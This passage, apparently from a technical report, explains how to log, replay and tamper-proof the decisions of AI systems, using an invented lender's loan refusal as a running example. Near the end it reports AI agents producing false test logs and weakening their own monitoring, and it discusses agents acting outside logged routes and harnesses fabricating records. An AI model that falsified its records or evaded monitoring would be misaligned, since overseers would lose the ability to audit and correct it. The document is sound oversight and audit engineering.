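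Many deployers cannot log a model's raw reasoning because the supplier withholds it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw reasoning. Recent models return a summary only if the customer requests it, and a different model writes that summary. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy of hidden reasoning and optional summaries. The lender could log such a summary but should label it as one model's account of another model's text. Companies that run their own models have more choice. For example, operators of gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, can see its raw reasoning, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

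Asking the model for its reasons afterwards cannot replace a record of the decision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes such a record from a rationale invented in retrospect. Even reasoning written at the time may not reflect what produced the answer, which limits how far anyone can use it as an explanation.

*TRACE* (2026) offers a possible compromise, a schema that replaces free-form reasoning with separate fields for a claim, its premises, the supporting evidence, criticisms, missing items, failed checks and the final verdict. The language model's entry might contain the claim "medium risk", cite note 204 as evidence and list proof of current employment as missing. An employee could check each item against the saved documents. The fields do not prove that the model relied on the evidence it cited, but a false or irrelevant citation would be easier to spot than in several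 pages of text.

A sensible policy for the lender would be to record the evidence, proposed action and outcome for every decision. Where a reasoning summary is available, the lender could add it under tighter access rules. It could use the summary to find leads to check, but not as proof of what caused the decision.

### How people and the system interacted

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, an ICML 2026 paper, argues that system logs can miss the cause of a failure even when they are technically complete. Many serious failures, on this view, come from confusion about who is responsible, poor delegation or oversight that exists only on paper. The paper proposes recording:

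- when authority passes between a person and the system;
- the system's declared role and the role it actually plays;
- points at which a person was supposed to exercise oversight;
- attempts to correct a misunderstanding or mistake;
- signs of whether the person and the system shared an understanding of the task;
- who owned the final decision.

Suppose the lender describes its system as advisory, but employee R-07 confirmed all 2,000 refusals in February after an average of four seconds each. The system was then in effect making the decisions. Each trace would correctly record that an employee had reviewed the case. Only a record of how R-07 used the screen would show how little reviewing R-07 did. Ojewale and colleagues make a similar point with an invented hospital assistant that drafts visit notes. After patients miss follow-up care, investigators need to know how often clinicians accepted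 the drafts with few edits.

The legal part of the argument is weaker. The interaction-trace paper calls ordinary logs "conformance-insufficient" for high-risk work involving people and AI, but Article 12, which covers logging, does not list most of the proposed fields. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty and finds a stronger basis for richer records in Article 14, which requires effective human oversight. A provider might therefore comply with Article 12 and still lack evidence that anyone could oversee the system properly. The practical case also needs more testing, since the examples in the interaction-trace paper are an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case about wrong advice from the airline's chatbot.

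Recording people's behaviour can require extra technical work and intrude on their privacy. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company whose new logging system identified the customer organisation but not the individual who oversaw a result. Identifying that person would have required changes to the login and logging systems and might have conflicted with data privacy. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers. The lender could record how long R-07 spent on each case but use the data only to investigate decisions, not to assess R-07's performance.

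### What a supplier's records leave out

*Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) tested which of seven items an outsider could recover from the traces of six widely used agent platforms and protocols. The items were the inputs, the policy behind the action, the operator's identity, the limits of the agent's authority, the reasoning, the action itself and the resulting state. The action was recoverable in all six cases and the reasoning in none. Three of the six lacked the policy, and one lacked the operator's identity. Amazon's Bedrock Agents and OpenAI's agent software did best, with six of the seven items.

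The pilot used one hand-made example per platform, not logs from real deployments, and Solozobov did the classification alone, using his own tool and schema. The scores therefore don't reliably rank the vendors, and a customer could add some of the missing items by changing its own settings. None of the seven items identifies the exact weights or the contents of memory, so a lender using a platform with a perfect score might still be unable to reconstruct the March state.

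With a hosted model, the lender can record everything it sent and received, the dated model name, the settings it chose and the supplier's request number. It cannot hash weights it has never held, or inspect a safety filter or hidden instruction that the supplier adds. It also has to trust some of the supplier's figures. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives the example of a test run that cost $66,772, more than 60% of it for hidden reasoning. If the supplier had overstated the hidden reasoning by 30%, the customer could have overpaid by more than $12,000 without being able to check.

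Ojewale and colleagues suggest a way for companies to connect their records without sharing everything. The supplier would keep its own log and give the lender a signed reference to the relevant entry, along with a few harmless details such as the model version and hashes of its files. An auditor with access to both companies' records could later confirm that they match. This works only if the supplier agrees and keeps its log. In the meantime, the lender could run Chauvin and colleagues' one-letter test, where the supplier's service allows it, and save the results with its traces. A sudden shift in the results on 3 March would at least show an investigator that something behind the model's name had changed.

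### Cost and privacy

The storage needed depends mainly on whether traces contain copies of the model or pointers to it. Suppose the lender handles 1,000 applications a day, its scoring model takes up 500 megabytes, and each trace takes up 50 kilobytes without the model. Copying the model into every trace would use about 500 gigabytes a day. Saving each nightly model once and pointing to it would use 550 megabytes a day, including 50 megabytes for the traces.

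Companies can also vary how much detail they record. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes three levels: lightweight traces with only the required fields, sampled traces with some of the logic and context, and full traces. Varying the detail may suit a system that makes millions of minor decisions. If the lender kept full traces for a random 1% of cases, there would be a 99% chance that the applicant had no full record. Keeping full traces only for refusals would protect her better but would make it harder to find out whether the system approved similar people. The lender would do better to keep the state identifiers, inputs and retrieved notes for every decision and save space by removing duplicate files.

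To limit personal data in the main log, Ojewale and colleagues suggest storing hashes and redacted summaries there, with pointers to fuller records under stricter access controls. *Traccia* (2026), which describes a governance platform, also attaches hashes of the input and output to each event. But hashing does not make personal data anonymous. If a trace contains the plain hash of a nine-digit identity number, somebody can hash all one billion possibilities to find the match. The lender would need to use a secret key when computing the hash or keep the number out of the main log.

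Memory adds a privacy problem that a static scoring model would not have. Note 204 came from another applicant's case, so giving the refused applicant her complete trace could reveal the other applicant's debts. She may need only a description of the note's role, though an auditor may need its original wording. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt events separately so that a company can disclose three out of a thousand without exposing the rest. The lender would need to divide the material more finely than that, because the trace contains both applicants' information.

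## Can a past decision be run again?

With a complete trace, the lender can try to replay a past decision by running it again from the recorded inputs and system state. Auditors call a similar test re-performance. An exact replay gives the same output as before. In a statistical replay, the lender runs the case many times and counts how often the recorded output appears. If a necessary part of the state no longer exists, the lender cannot replay the decision and has only the record.

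A single decision can involve all three. The lender can reload its own scoring model, so it should be able to reproduce the applicant's score of 0.41. The language model that labelled her "medium" runs on a supplier's computers and may answer differently each time, so the lender can only replay that step statistically. If the supplier has retired the model by May, the lender can't rerun that step at all, but it can still feed the recorded label to the scoring model and check the rest of the calculation.

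### What exact replay needs

An exact replay needs the materials that the trace records or points to, including the weights, memory, retrieved data, decoding settings, any random seeds and the tools' replies. It also needs the software that ran the models, including the same library versions, and the same type and number of processors. The sample trace of the 3 March refusal is missing both the software and processor details.

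The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2, a model from Meta, inserts the current date, an input that is easy to overlook. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that tests spread over two calendar days produced different outputs for up to 37.6% of prompts in comparisons that would otherwise have shown no differences. The effect looked like a hardware problem. If the lender used such a template and replayed the March case in May, it would unknowingly give the model a different prompt.

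Rerunning a decision takes particular care if the system used tools. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the system calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the experimenter supplies the tools' saved replies. A live rerun in May would fetch the applicant's current credit file and might send her a second refusal letter. A controlled replay avoids both problems, but it needs a rule for handling any request that the model didn't make in March. NovaFabric, an open-source recorder for AI agents, stops with an error when it meets such a request.

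Some systems save the language model's replies too. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a program that stores each reply under a hash of the full request. During a replay, the program uses the stored reply instead of calling the model again. In strict mode, it compares the new run with the old one event by event and reports the first difference. This would let the lender check that its software turns a "medium" label into a refusal, but not whether the model would choose "medium" again. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes running a hosted model again as "a new experiment, not a reproduction".

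Saved files are of little use if nobody can find the right ones. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this with 44 records from a system that develops trading strategies. A language model acting as auditor had to find the evidence for each decision within a fixed number of lookups. When the files were organised by stage and linked to one another, it found all the evidence, and every decision could be replayed. When the same files were unorganised, it found 43.2% of the evidence, and no decision could be replayed. The lookup limit partly explains the gap, since an auditor allowed more lookups might have found more.

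### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

At temperature 0, a language model always chooses the most probable next token, so chance should play no part. In practice the output can still vary, because computers round numbers and the result depends on the order in which they add them. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits:

(1000 + 4) + 4 → 1000 + 4 → 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) → 1000 + 8 → 1010

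In the first sum, 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 both times, so the result is 1,000. In the second, the fours are added together first, and 1,008 rounds up to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits, but a language model performs billions of additions for each token.

Researchers disagree about what changes the order of operations. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the change to parallel threads (strands of work inside the processor) that run in a varying order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, disputes this. It reports that one matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), gave identical results. According to the article, running a language model normally involves no operation whose order depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

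Thinking Machines attributes the variation to server load. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and its software picks a fast way to divide up the additions for a batch of that size. Each processor core can do whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but when it is small, the software may split one long sum among several cores and then combine their partial results. This changes the order of the additions, which can affect the rounding. The applicant's label could therefore depend on how busy the supplier's server was at 09:14, though not on the other customers' data.

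The resulting differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable. But each token depends on the ones before it, so one change can alter everything that follows. Thinking Machines gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

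Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of hardware as well as batch size by running four models on mathematics and programming tests in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the configurations. The length of its answers typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. The test has only 30 problems, so a single answer changes accuracy by 3.3 points, but the number format clearly mattered because both kinds of variation fell to zero with 32-bit numbers.

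The two models that reasoned at length varied more than the two that did not. Rounding has few chances to change a one-word label such as "medium" unless the model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning first.

### What identical outputs cost

Yuan and colleagues report that calculating in 32-bit format roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their LayerCast method stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit, and outputs diverged on fewer than 3.4% of test problems.

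Thinking Machines made the order of additions the same for every batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds without the change, 55 seconds with its first version and 42 seconds with an improved version.

On a shared server, one customer's need for repeatable answers may slow everyone's requests. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 11 requests together, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. Total output fell from 931 tokens a second to about 415, because the whole batch had to use the slower, repeatable method. Their alternative generates tokens at full speed, rechecks them in groups of fixed size and redoes any that don't match. Only requests that need repeatable answers go through the check, and more than half of those needed no correction. *CoRun* (2026)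 instead pads batches so that the model always receives a repeatable shape.

A setting labelled "deterministic" doesn't guarantee identical results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as raw scores for each token that are identical to the last bit when the model, configuration, prompt and starting seed are the same. The paper tests the deterministic modes of two widely used programs, vLLM and SGLang, varying the batch, the way the program split up the prompt and its reuse of earlier calculations. Most configurations passed every comparison on one Llama model, but on Google's Gemma 3 4B every configuration failed some comparisons of each kind. A mismatch in raw scores may not change the chosen token, but it makes an exact replay less certain.

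Their own program, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and they have a computer-checked proof of its design. It generates tokens faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but more slowly than the ordinary modes.

That guarantee depends on using the same hardware, which a lender may no longer own when a complaint arrives. Cooper and colleagues wrote new routines for the layers that do most of a model's arithmetic, and those layers gave identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPU. Their method ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. It does not cover the model's other operations, which could still give different results on different chips.

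All of these methods must be in use when the system makes the original decision. If rounding determined the applicant's label on 3 March, a repeatable program run in May could give the other label every time. The lender also can't turn on such a method inside a supplier's service.

### Comparing many runs

If the lender can't replay a decision exactly, it can still learn a lot by rerunning the model many times. Suppose it runs the language model on the saved March prompt 200 times and gets "medium" 188 times and "high" 12 times. The recorded label, "medium", is then typical of the model, though about 6% of runs gave her a different label.

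Suppose instead that "medium" never appears. If the model gave that label with probability *p*, the chance of missing it in 200 independent runs would be

(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰

which is about 5% when *p* is 1.5%. The lender could conclude that the recorded label was either very unusual or came from a different state, and it would have good reason to look for a missing input or a changed model. The reruns should also cover a range of server loads. If the lender sends them all one at a time to an idle machine, it may see less variation than there was on a busy morning.

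The lender must also decide which parts of a rerun have to match the original. Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 runs of AI agents on two sets of invented financial tasks. On the data-repair tasks, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 ran each case three times. All three runs reached the same decision in 84% of cases, used the same set of tools in 56% and called them in the same order in 26%. In one case, about a negative trade price, all three runs ended in a decision to quarantine the record, but only one also called the tool that alerts a person. The requests to Claude left the temperature at its default, so ordinary sampling may explain much of this variation.

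The opposite also happened in three cases, where another model used the same tools in the same order every time but reached different decisions. Checking only the decision or only the sequence of tool calls can therefore miss a difference in the other.

Agreement also depends on the number of runs. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another answer 10% of the time, the chance that *k* runs all agree is

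0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

or 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. A vendor that reports "identical in every run" after three runs has shown much less than one that reports it after 100.

### Rebuilding an earlier state

Before it can rerun anything, the lender has to restore the state of 3 March. For memory, an efficient method is to save a full copy, or snapshot, at intervals and log every change in between. To recover the memory as of 09:14, the lender loads the midnight snapshot and applies the additions, edits and deletions logged up to that time. *ChronoMem* (2026) uses this design for agents' memory. More frequent snapshots take up more space but make restoration faster, because there are fewer changes to apply. After a restoration, the system must also behave as if it had never seen any later notes.

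*LEDGER* (2026) separates the time when a fact was true from the time when the system recorded it. Suppose the credit bureau reports on 10 April that the applicant has had a job since January. She was employed on 3 March, but the system had not yet recorded it. A replay must use only what the system had recorded by 3 March, while a review of whether the refusal was fair should also consider the correction, so the lender needs to store both dates. *LEDGER* assumes that the two dates are the same, which would not work for late corrections.

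LEDGER also removes deleted facts from both current and historical answers. If the borrower described in note 204 asks for erasure and the lender deletes the note in the same way, the lender can no longer replay the applicant's case in full.

A log of changes is less reliable for rebuilding weights. In principle, the lender could start from an old model and repeat each night's training on the saved data. But Thinking Machines notes that training, unlike ordinary use, commonly includes an operation that adds numbers in an order that can depend on which core finishes first. The repeated training could therefore produce slightly different weights, and training on later nights would build on the difference. Saving each night's finished weights avoids this problem.

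Storage then depends on how much of the model changes. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 GB:

183 nightly copies × 140 GB = 25,620 GB, or about 25.6 TB

That covers roughly six months, the minimum time the EU AI Act requires logs to be kept. If the model updated every five hours, as Cursor's Composer does, there would be about 878 versions over the same period, and storing them would take 123 TB.

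Many developers leave the main weights fixed and train only a small add-on, called an adapter. If each adapter is 200 MB, 183 nightly copies take about 37 GB, and one copy of the base model takes another 140 GB. Keeping 183 full copies of the lender's 500 MB scoring model would take about 92 GB. For systems like these, storage cost is a weak excuse for not keeping old versions. A company that retrains all of a large model could save space by deleting versions that were not used for any decision it still has to account for.

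### When the supplier has changed the model

A lender cannot take a snapshot of a model held only by its supplier. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers and found that only five document an identifier that customers can use to stay on one fixed version. They also warn that repeatable settings do not guarantee that the model stays the same. Temperature 0 or a fixed seed reduces variation within one version, but the supplier may later replace or withdraw that version.

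The lender could prepare by using a model with downloadable weights and keeping a copy, or by negotiating a contract that gives it access to old versions for as long as customers can complain. It could also run a standard set of a few hundred invented applications every day and save the answers. These would show how a retired model treated similar cases and when its behaviour changed, though they wouldn't make the model available again.

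### Checking which model gave an answer

Even while a model is still available, customers usually have to trust that the supplier is running the one it names. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls secretly using a different one "model substitution". A supplier can save money by using a smaller model or by quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), an earlier study by Gao and colleagues found that the outputs of 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models differed statistically from those of the original weights.

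Such tests need only ordinary answers from the service, but they show only how the service behaves when tested. A supplier that substitutes a cheaper model on some requests, or only when it is busy, might pass a test in May even if it used the wrong model on 3 March.

Someone who has the weights can check a particular saved output. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, feed the recorded text through a trusted copy of the model and work out which token that copy would have chosen at each position. They then calculate

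δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T·g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t\*] + T·g[t\*])

Here t\* is the recorded token and t̂ is the token the trusted copy generates. ℓ is the copy's raw score for a token, T is the temperature and g is random noise generated from the seed. If the tokens match, δ is zero. A small δ suggests harmless rounding, and many large ones suggest a different model or setting. At temperature 0 the noise has no effect, so the check would work on the lender's trace even though it has no seed. The method distinguished a model quantized to four bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A one-word label is far shorter than that, so the lender would have to pool the labels from many applications.

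Customers of closed models cannot do this, as Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out, because they don't have the weights or the supplier's hidden instructions. They need evidence from the supplier, which can take several forms:

- **A signed receipt** names the model. It is cheap, but the supplier that signs it is also the party under suspicion.
- **An activation fingerprint** is a short summary of the model's internal calculations. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a supplier could produce the text in some other way, run the stated model over it afterwards and obtain a valid fingerprint. Someone with the weights also has to check it.
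- **Trusted hardware** certifies which program ran. It is fast, but the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer.
- **A zero-knowledge proof** shows mathematically that a particular model produced the output, without revealing the weights.

Proofs give the strongest assurance and have been the slowest to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that customers can check a proof in seconds or less. Generating one can take nearly 15 minutes for a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. The fastest entry in their comparison comes from a vendor, Attestable, which reports generating proofs at 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters.

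A proof applies to weights that the supplier has committed to in advance, so a self-updating system needs a new commitment after each change to its weights. One system in the comparison takes 156 to 554 seconds to commit to models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, which would be manageable for nightly updates but not for updates after every case.

Song notes that many proofs cover a whole-number approximation of the model, which can give different answers from the version that customers use. FlashProve-Next instead proves random samples of the actual calculation. Its default setting could let a supplier skip just under half of the computation without being caught. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation takes 6.6 times as many samples. The design would catch a supplier that switched the whole request to a cheaper model, which is a more likely way to save money than skipping part of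 the computation.

### What a matching result means

If the lender restores the March state, runs the case and again gets "medium", 0.41 and a refusal, the match is good evidence that the trace contains enough to reproduce the decision. It is weaker evidence that the lender restored the right version, because the models from 2 March and 3 March might both give 0.41 after rounding. Comparing more decimal places, or replaying several hundred decisions from the same day, would help distinguish the two models.

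The match does not explain why the system refused her, because the second run only repeats the calculation. The two runs will match even if the decision was unfair. If the system misread her credit file in March, an exact replay will repeat the error.

Replay is still useful for finding reasons, because the lender can rerun the case with one thing changed, such as note 204 removed, and see whether the label changes. One changed label would prove little if 6% of reruns with nothing changed also give a different label. But if "medium" appeared in 188 of 200 runs with the note and only 40 of 200 without it, the lender could be confident that the note affected the label. It would then have to put the new label through the March scoring model to find out whether she would have got the loan without the note.

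## What makes a log tamper-evident, and what does that leave unproved?

A replay is only as reliable as the trace it starts from. Suppose the applicant complains, and an employee at the lender then deletes note 204 from her trace. A colleague who replays the case without the note might conclude that it never influenced the applicant's label. A tamper-evident log lets a later reader detect the deletion, but it can't prevent it.

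### Hashes and hash chains

The lender's trace already uses hashes to identify files. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns an input of any size into a 32-byte code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same code.

Storing a hash beside each log entry gives little protection, because an employee who edits the entry can calculate a new hash for it. A hash chain links the entries together. The hash of entry *i* is

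hᵢ = hash(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

where eᵢ is the content of the entry and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the entry before it. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry. If the refusal is entry 142 in a log of 1,000, editing it changes its own hash and the 858 that follow. Deleting the entry or swapping it with another also changes the later hashes.

However, the employee could recalculate all 859 hashes in well under a second and produce a consistent chain. A reader can detect the change only by comparing the chain with an original hash from entry 142 or later.

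Long chains are also slow to check. To confirm that entry 142 belongs to the log, a reader who holds the newest hash has to work through every entry after it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that checking one randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million might require 800 MB of data.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree shortens the proof by combining hashes in pairs. Take eight events whose hashes are A to H. The logging program combines them in three rounds:

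AB = hash(A, B), CD = hash(C, D), EF = hash(E, F), GH = hash(G, H)

ABCD = hash(AB, CD), EFGH = hash(EF, GH)

root = hash(ABCD, EFGH)

Suppose the refusal is the third event and an auditor already holds the root. The lender gives the auditor the event itself and three sibling hashes: D, AB and EFGH. The auditor then calculates:

1. C = hash(third event)
2. CD = hash(C, D)
3. ABCD = hash(AB, CD)
4. root = hash(ABCD, EFGH)

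If the result matches the auditor's root, the event was in the log in that form when the lender produced the root. The auditor doesn't need to see the other seven events. To pass off an altered event, the lender would have to find sibling hashes that led to the same root, which is as impractical as finding two inputs with the same hash.

Each step up the tree doubles the number of events covered, so a log twice as long needs only one more sibling hash. Three hashes are enough for 2³ = 8 events, and 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes, are enough for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. For the log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype returned a 3 KB proof instead of the 800 MB.

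They also showed how to prove efficiently that a log has only grown. Suppose the auditor saved the root, ABCD, yesterday, when the log held four events. Today the log holds eight, and the lender supplies the new root and EFGH. If hash(ABCD, EFGH) equals the new root, today's log begins with the same four events as yesterday's. Some log sizes require a few more hashes, but the proof stays short.

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify secure websites, uses both kinds of proof. According to *Right to History* (2026), it protects billions of certificates.

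### Lodging the newest hash elsewhere

Neither structure helps if the lender holds the only copy of the newest hash or root, because the lender could rewrite the log and replace that value to match. A digital signature doesn't prevent this if the lender has the signing key. The lender needs to give a copy of the hash or root to somebody outside its control, which engineers call anchoring.

The two foundational works on these logs assume different adversaries. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, consider a machine that an attacker later captures. Their method prevents the attacker from reading entries written before the capture, and from changing or destroying them undetected. Crosby and Wallach never trust the party that keeps the log. That assumption suits the applicant's dispute better, since the lender itself might want to change the record.

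*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source logging package that relies on an outside witness, which periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. If the witness recorded a count of 1,000 and the latest hash at midnight on 3 March, the lender cannot later remove entry 142 and present the remaining 999 as the full log. A witness that the lender runs itself would reassure the lender but not the applicant.

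Someone must also check the log against the stored hash. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log is not tamper-evident if its keeper knows that nobody will check a particular hash. The keeper could also maintain two versions of the log, known as a fork. The lender might show one version to its supervisor and the other to the applicant's lawyer. Each would pass every internal check, so auditors must compare their roots to detect the fraud.

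The main places to lodge a hash differ in whom the reader has to trust:

| Method | How it works | Whom or what the reader must trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | The storage refuses to overwrite a saved file | Whoever administers the storage | If that is the lender, an outsider still depends on the lender |
| Timestamping | An authority signs the hash together with the time | The authority and its signing key | The lender could have two versions stamped and later show only one |
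| Transparency log | A public log accepts the hash and proves that it has only grown | The log's operator and the people who check it | Both sides must accept the same log |
| Public blockchain | Many computers keep copies of a shared ledger and agree on additions | The continued operation of the network | It charges fees, and entries are very hard to remove |

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an auditor must still trust the organisation under examination if that organisation runs the append-only log. Timestamping is stronger because the lender would have to prepare a false version at the time, before it knew the applicant would complain.

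Bindschaedler and colleagues, who designed the Agent Flight Recorder, think hash chains with write-once storage are enough for internal audits. If the parties have already agreed on an auditor, they think a timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. They see a case for a public blockchain when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral intermediary. They argued for these conclusions but did not test the alternatives side by side.

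A regulator could name a timestamping service for all lenders, and the applicant could rely on that instead of a blockchain, even though she never had a chance to choose an intermediary. A blockchain also stores only the root, so if the lender loses the trace, the root shows that a record existed but not what it contained.

### The Agent Flight Recorder's tests

The Flight Recorder combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and a public blockchain. It groups events into batches called epochs and calculates

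Rₜ = hash(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁)

where Mₜ is the Merkle root of epoch *t* and Rₜ₋₁ is the previous epoch's result. The recorder publishes only the 32-byte Rₜ and a pointer to the previous entry. Because the epochs are chained, a reader can notice if a whole epoch is missing.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested four attacks, each at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events: editing an event, deleting one, reordering events and creating a fork. The hash chain alone detected every reordering but only nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the final event because no later event could reveal them. Adding Merkle trees allowed the system to detect these changes too. It detected none of the forks until it also compared its results with roots on the blockchain, and then it detected all ten. The system raised no false alarms.

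These results mainly confirm that the program implements the mathematics correctly. They do not measure how often a company would catch a real intruder, who might attack differently. For example, an intruder might delete the newest entries, which the company can detect only if it also keeps a copy of the log on another machine.

Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. About one event in a hundred took 30 milliseconds or more, because the recorder had to close an epoch and sign a blockchain transaction. These delays are negligible for the lender, which took 24 seconds to issue a refusal.

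Most of the measurements come from synthetic workloads. The only real data were five runs of a coding agent, with 38 events in total. On those runs, the full system took about 14 microseconds longer per event than plain logging.

Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the cost of anchoring from assumed fees and 100 transactions on a test network. Anchoring 100,000 events in epochs of 100 would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain, or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Smaller epochs leave less time for undetected changes but cost more. Anchoring the same events in epochs of ten would cost $22.95 on the cheaper network.

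At those prices, a lender that records one event for each of its 1,000 daily applications would pay about $8 a year if it anchored them in epochs of 100. But each epoch would last almost two and a half hours, during which an intruder could rewrite events that the lender had not yet anchored. Anchoring once a minute would cost about $1,200 a year, which is still a small sum for a lender.

### False entries in an intact log

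A hash chain protects whatever the logging program writes, including false statements. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* by modifying the harness of Aider, a coding agent. The harness is the program that connects the model to its tools and writes the record. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 false records passed the harness's own hash-chain check, because nobody had changed them after they were written.

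Records can also be misleading when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model again and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, it dropped replies for this or a similar reason in 19, but each saved record looked complete.

Careful reading is a poor way to detect tampering. Dai and colleagues altered copies of 115 records and asked AI models and people to identify the altered copies. One model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

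Comparing the harness's record with a second one worked much better. Dai and colleagues placed a separate program between the harness and the model to save every message and log the processes and file changes on the harness's machine. They treated anything found only in this second record as a possible omission from the harness's record, and anything found only in the harness's record as a possible fabrication.

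The comparison detected all 28 false Aider records. In a further test with rules fixed in advance, it detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

A second record can also miss false data. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before showing it to the model, so the saved messages contained the false result too. The process log still showed the failure in all 11 runs where there was one to hide. But that log held only a code for success or failure, so it could not have revealed a false credit score returned by a program that ran normally.

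### Events that never reach the log

It is harder to establish that a log is complete than that its entries are unaltered. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explains why with two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two emails, both approved. In the other, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of its log. The logs are identical, so a checker who reads only the log cannot tell which history occurred, and therefore cannot establish that every email had approval. Signing the log makes no difference, because the signatures would also be identical.

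Zhao describes a hypothetical company whose agent keeps a signed, hash-chained log. The log passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its normal route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. The gateway's record reveals the discrepancy but doesn't show who sent the fourth email.

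It is therefore easier to disprove the claim that every email the agent sent was approved than to support it. A single email from the agent disproves the claim if a complete list of approvals contains none for that email. Supporting the claim requires evidence that the records include every email the agent sent, for example by showing that every message must pass through a gateway.

The lender could apply the same idea by having its application form number each case before the AI system receives it. A number missing from the log would then reveal a case with no logged decision. The lender could also compare the logged refusals with the letters its mailing company sent. If the company sent 6,214 refusal letters in March and the log contains 6,213 refusals, at least one entry is missing.

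Changes to a self-updating system's own state are harder to check this way, because no letter goes out when the system adds a note to its memory. The lender would need to have the database that stores the notes keep its own record of every addition, edit and deletion, and to prevent the system from storing notes anywhere else. The training service could likewise record each new set of weights, and the lender could compare those records with the models it put into use.

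Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that the Flight Recorder captures every action. If an action bypasses it, there is no record to protect. They suggest that trusted hardware could certify that the gateway for tool calls was running an approved, unmodified program. That would make a bypass harder, but it would not cover actions that did not go through the gateway.

### Keeping the recorder out of reach

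An intruder who controls the recording machine can write false entries from then on, and the hash chain will still verify. Anchoring protects only what the lender has already lodged elsewhere. Suppose the lender anchors its log at 09:00 and 10:00, and an intruder takes over at 09:40. The intruder cannot change entries from before 09:00 without being detected, but could still rewrite the applicant's 09:14 refusal before the next anchoring. Copying each entry to another machine as it arrives would protect the 09:14 entry, but entries written after 09:40 could still be false.

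The AI system itself can cause similar problems. The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-improving coding agent, reported in 2025 that the agent had produced false test logs. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had described cases of its agents weakening their own monitoring.

The recorder should therefore run outside the AI system's control. The lender's system could have permission to send it events, but not to edit old entries, change the recorder's settings or use its signing key. These limits must also apply to any tools the system writes or installs later.

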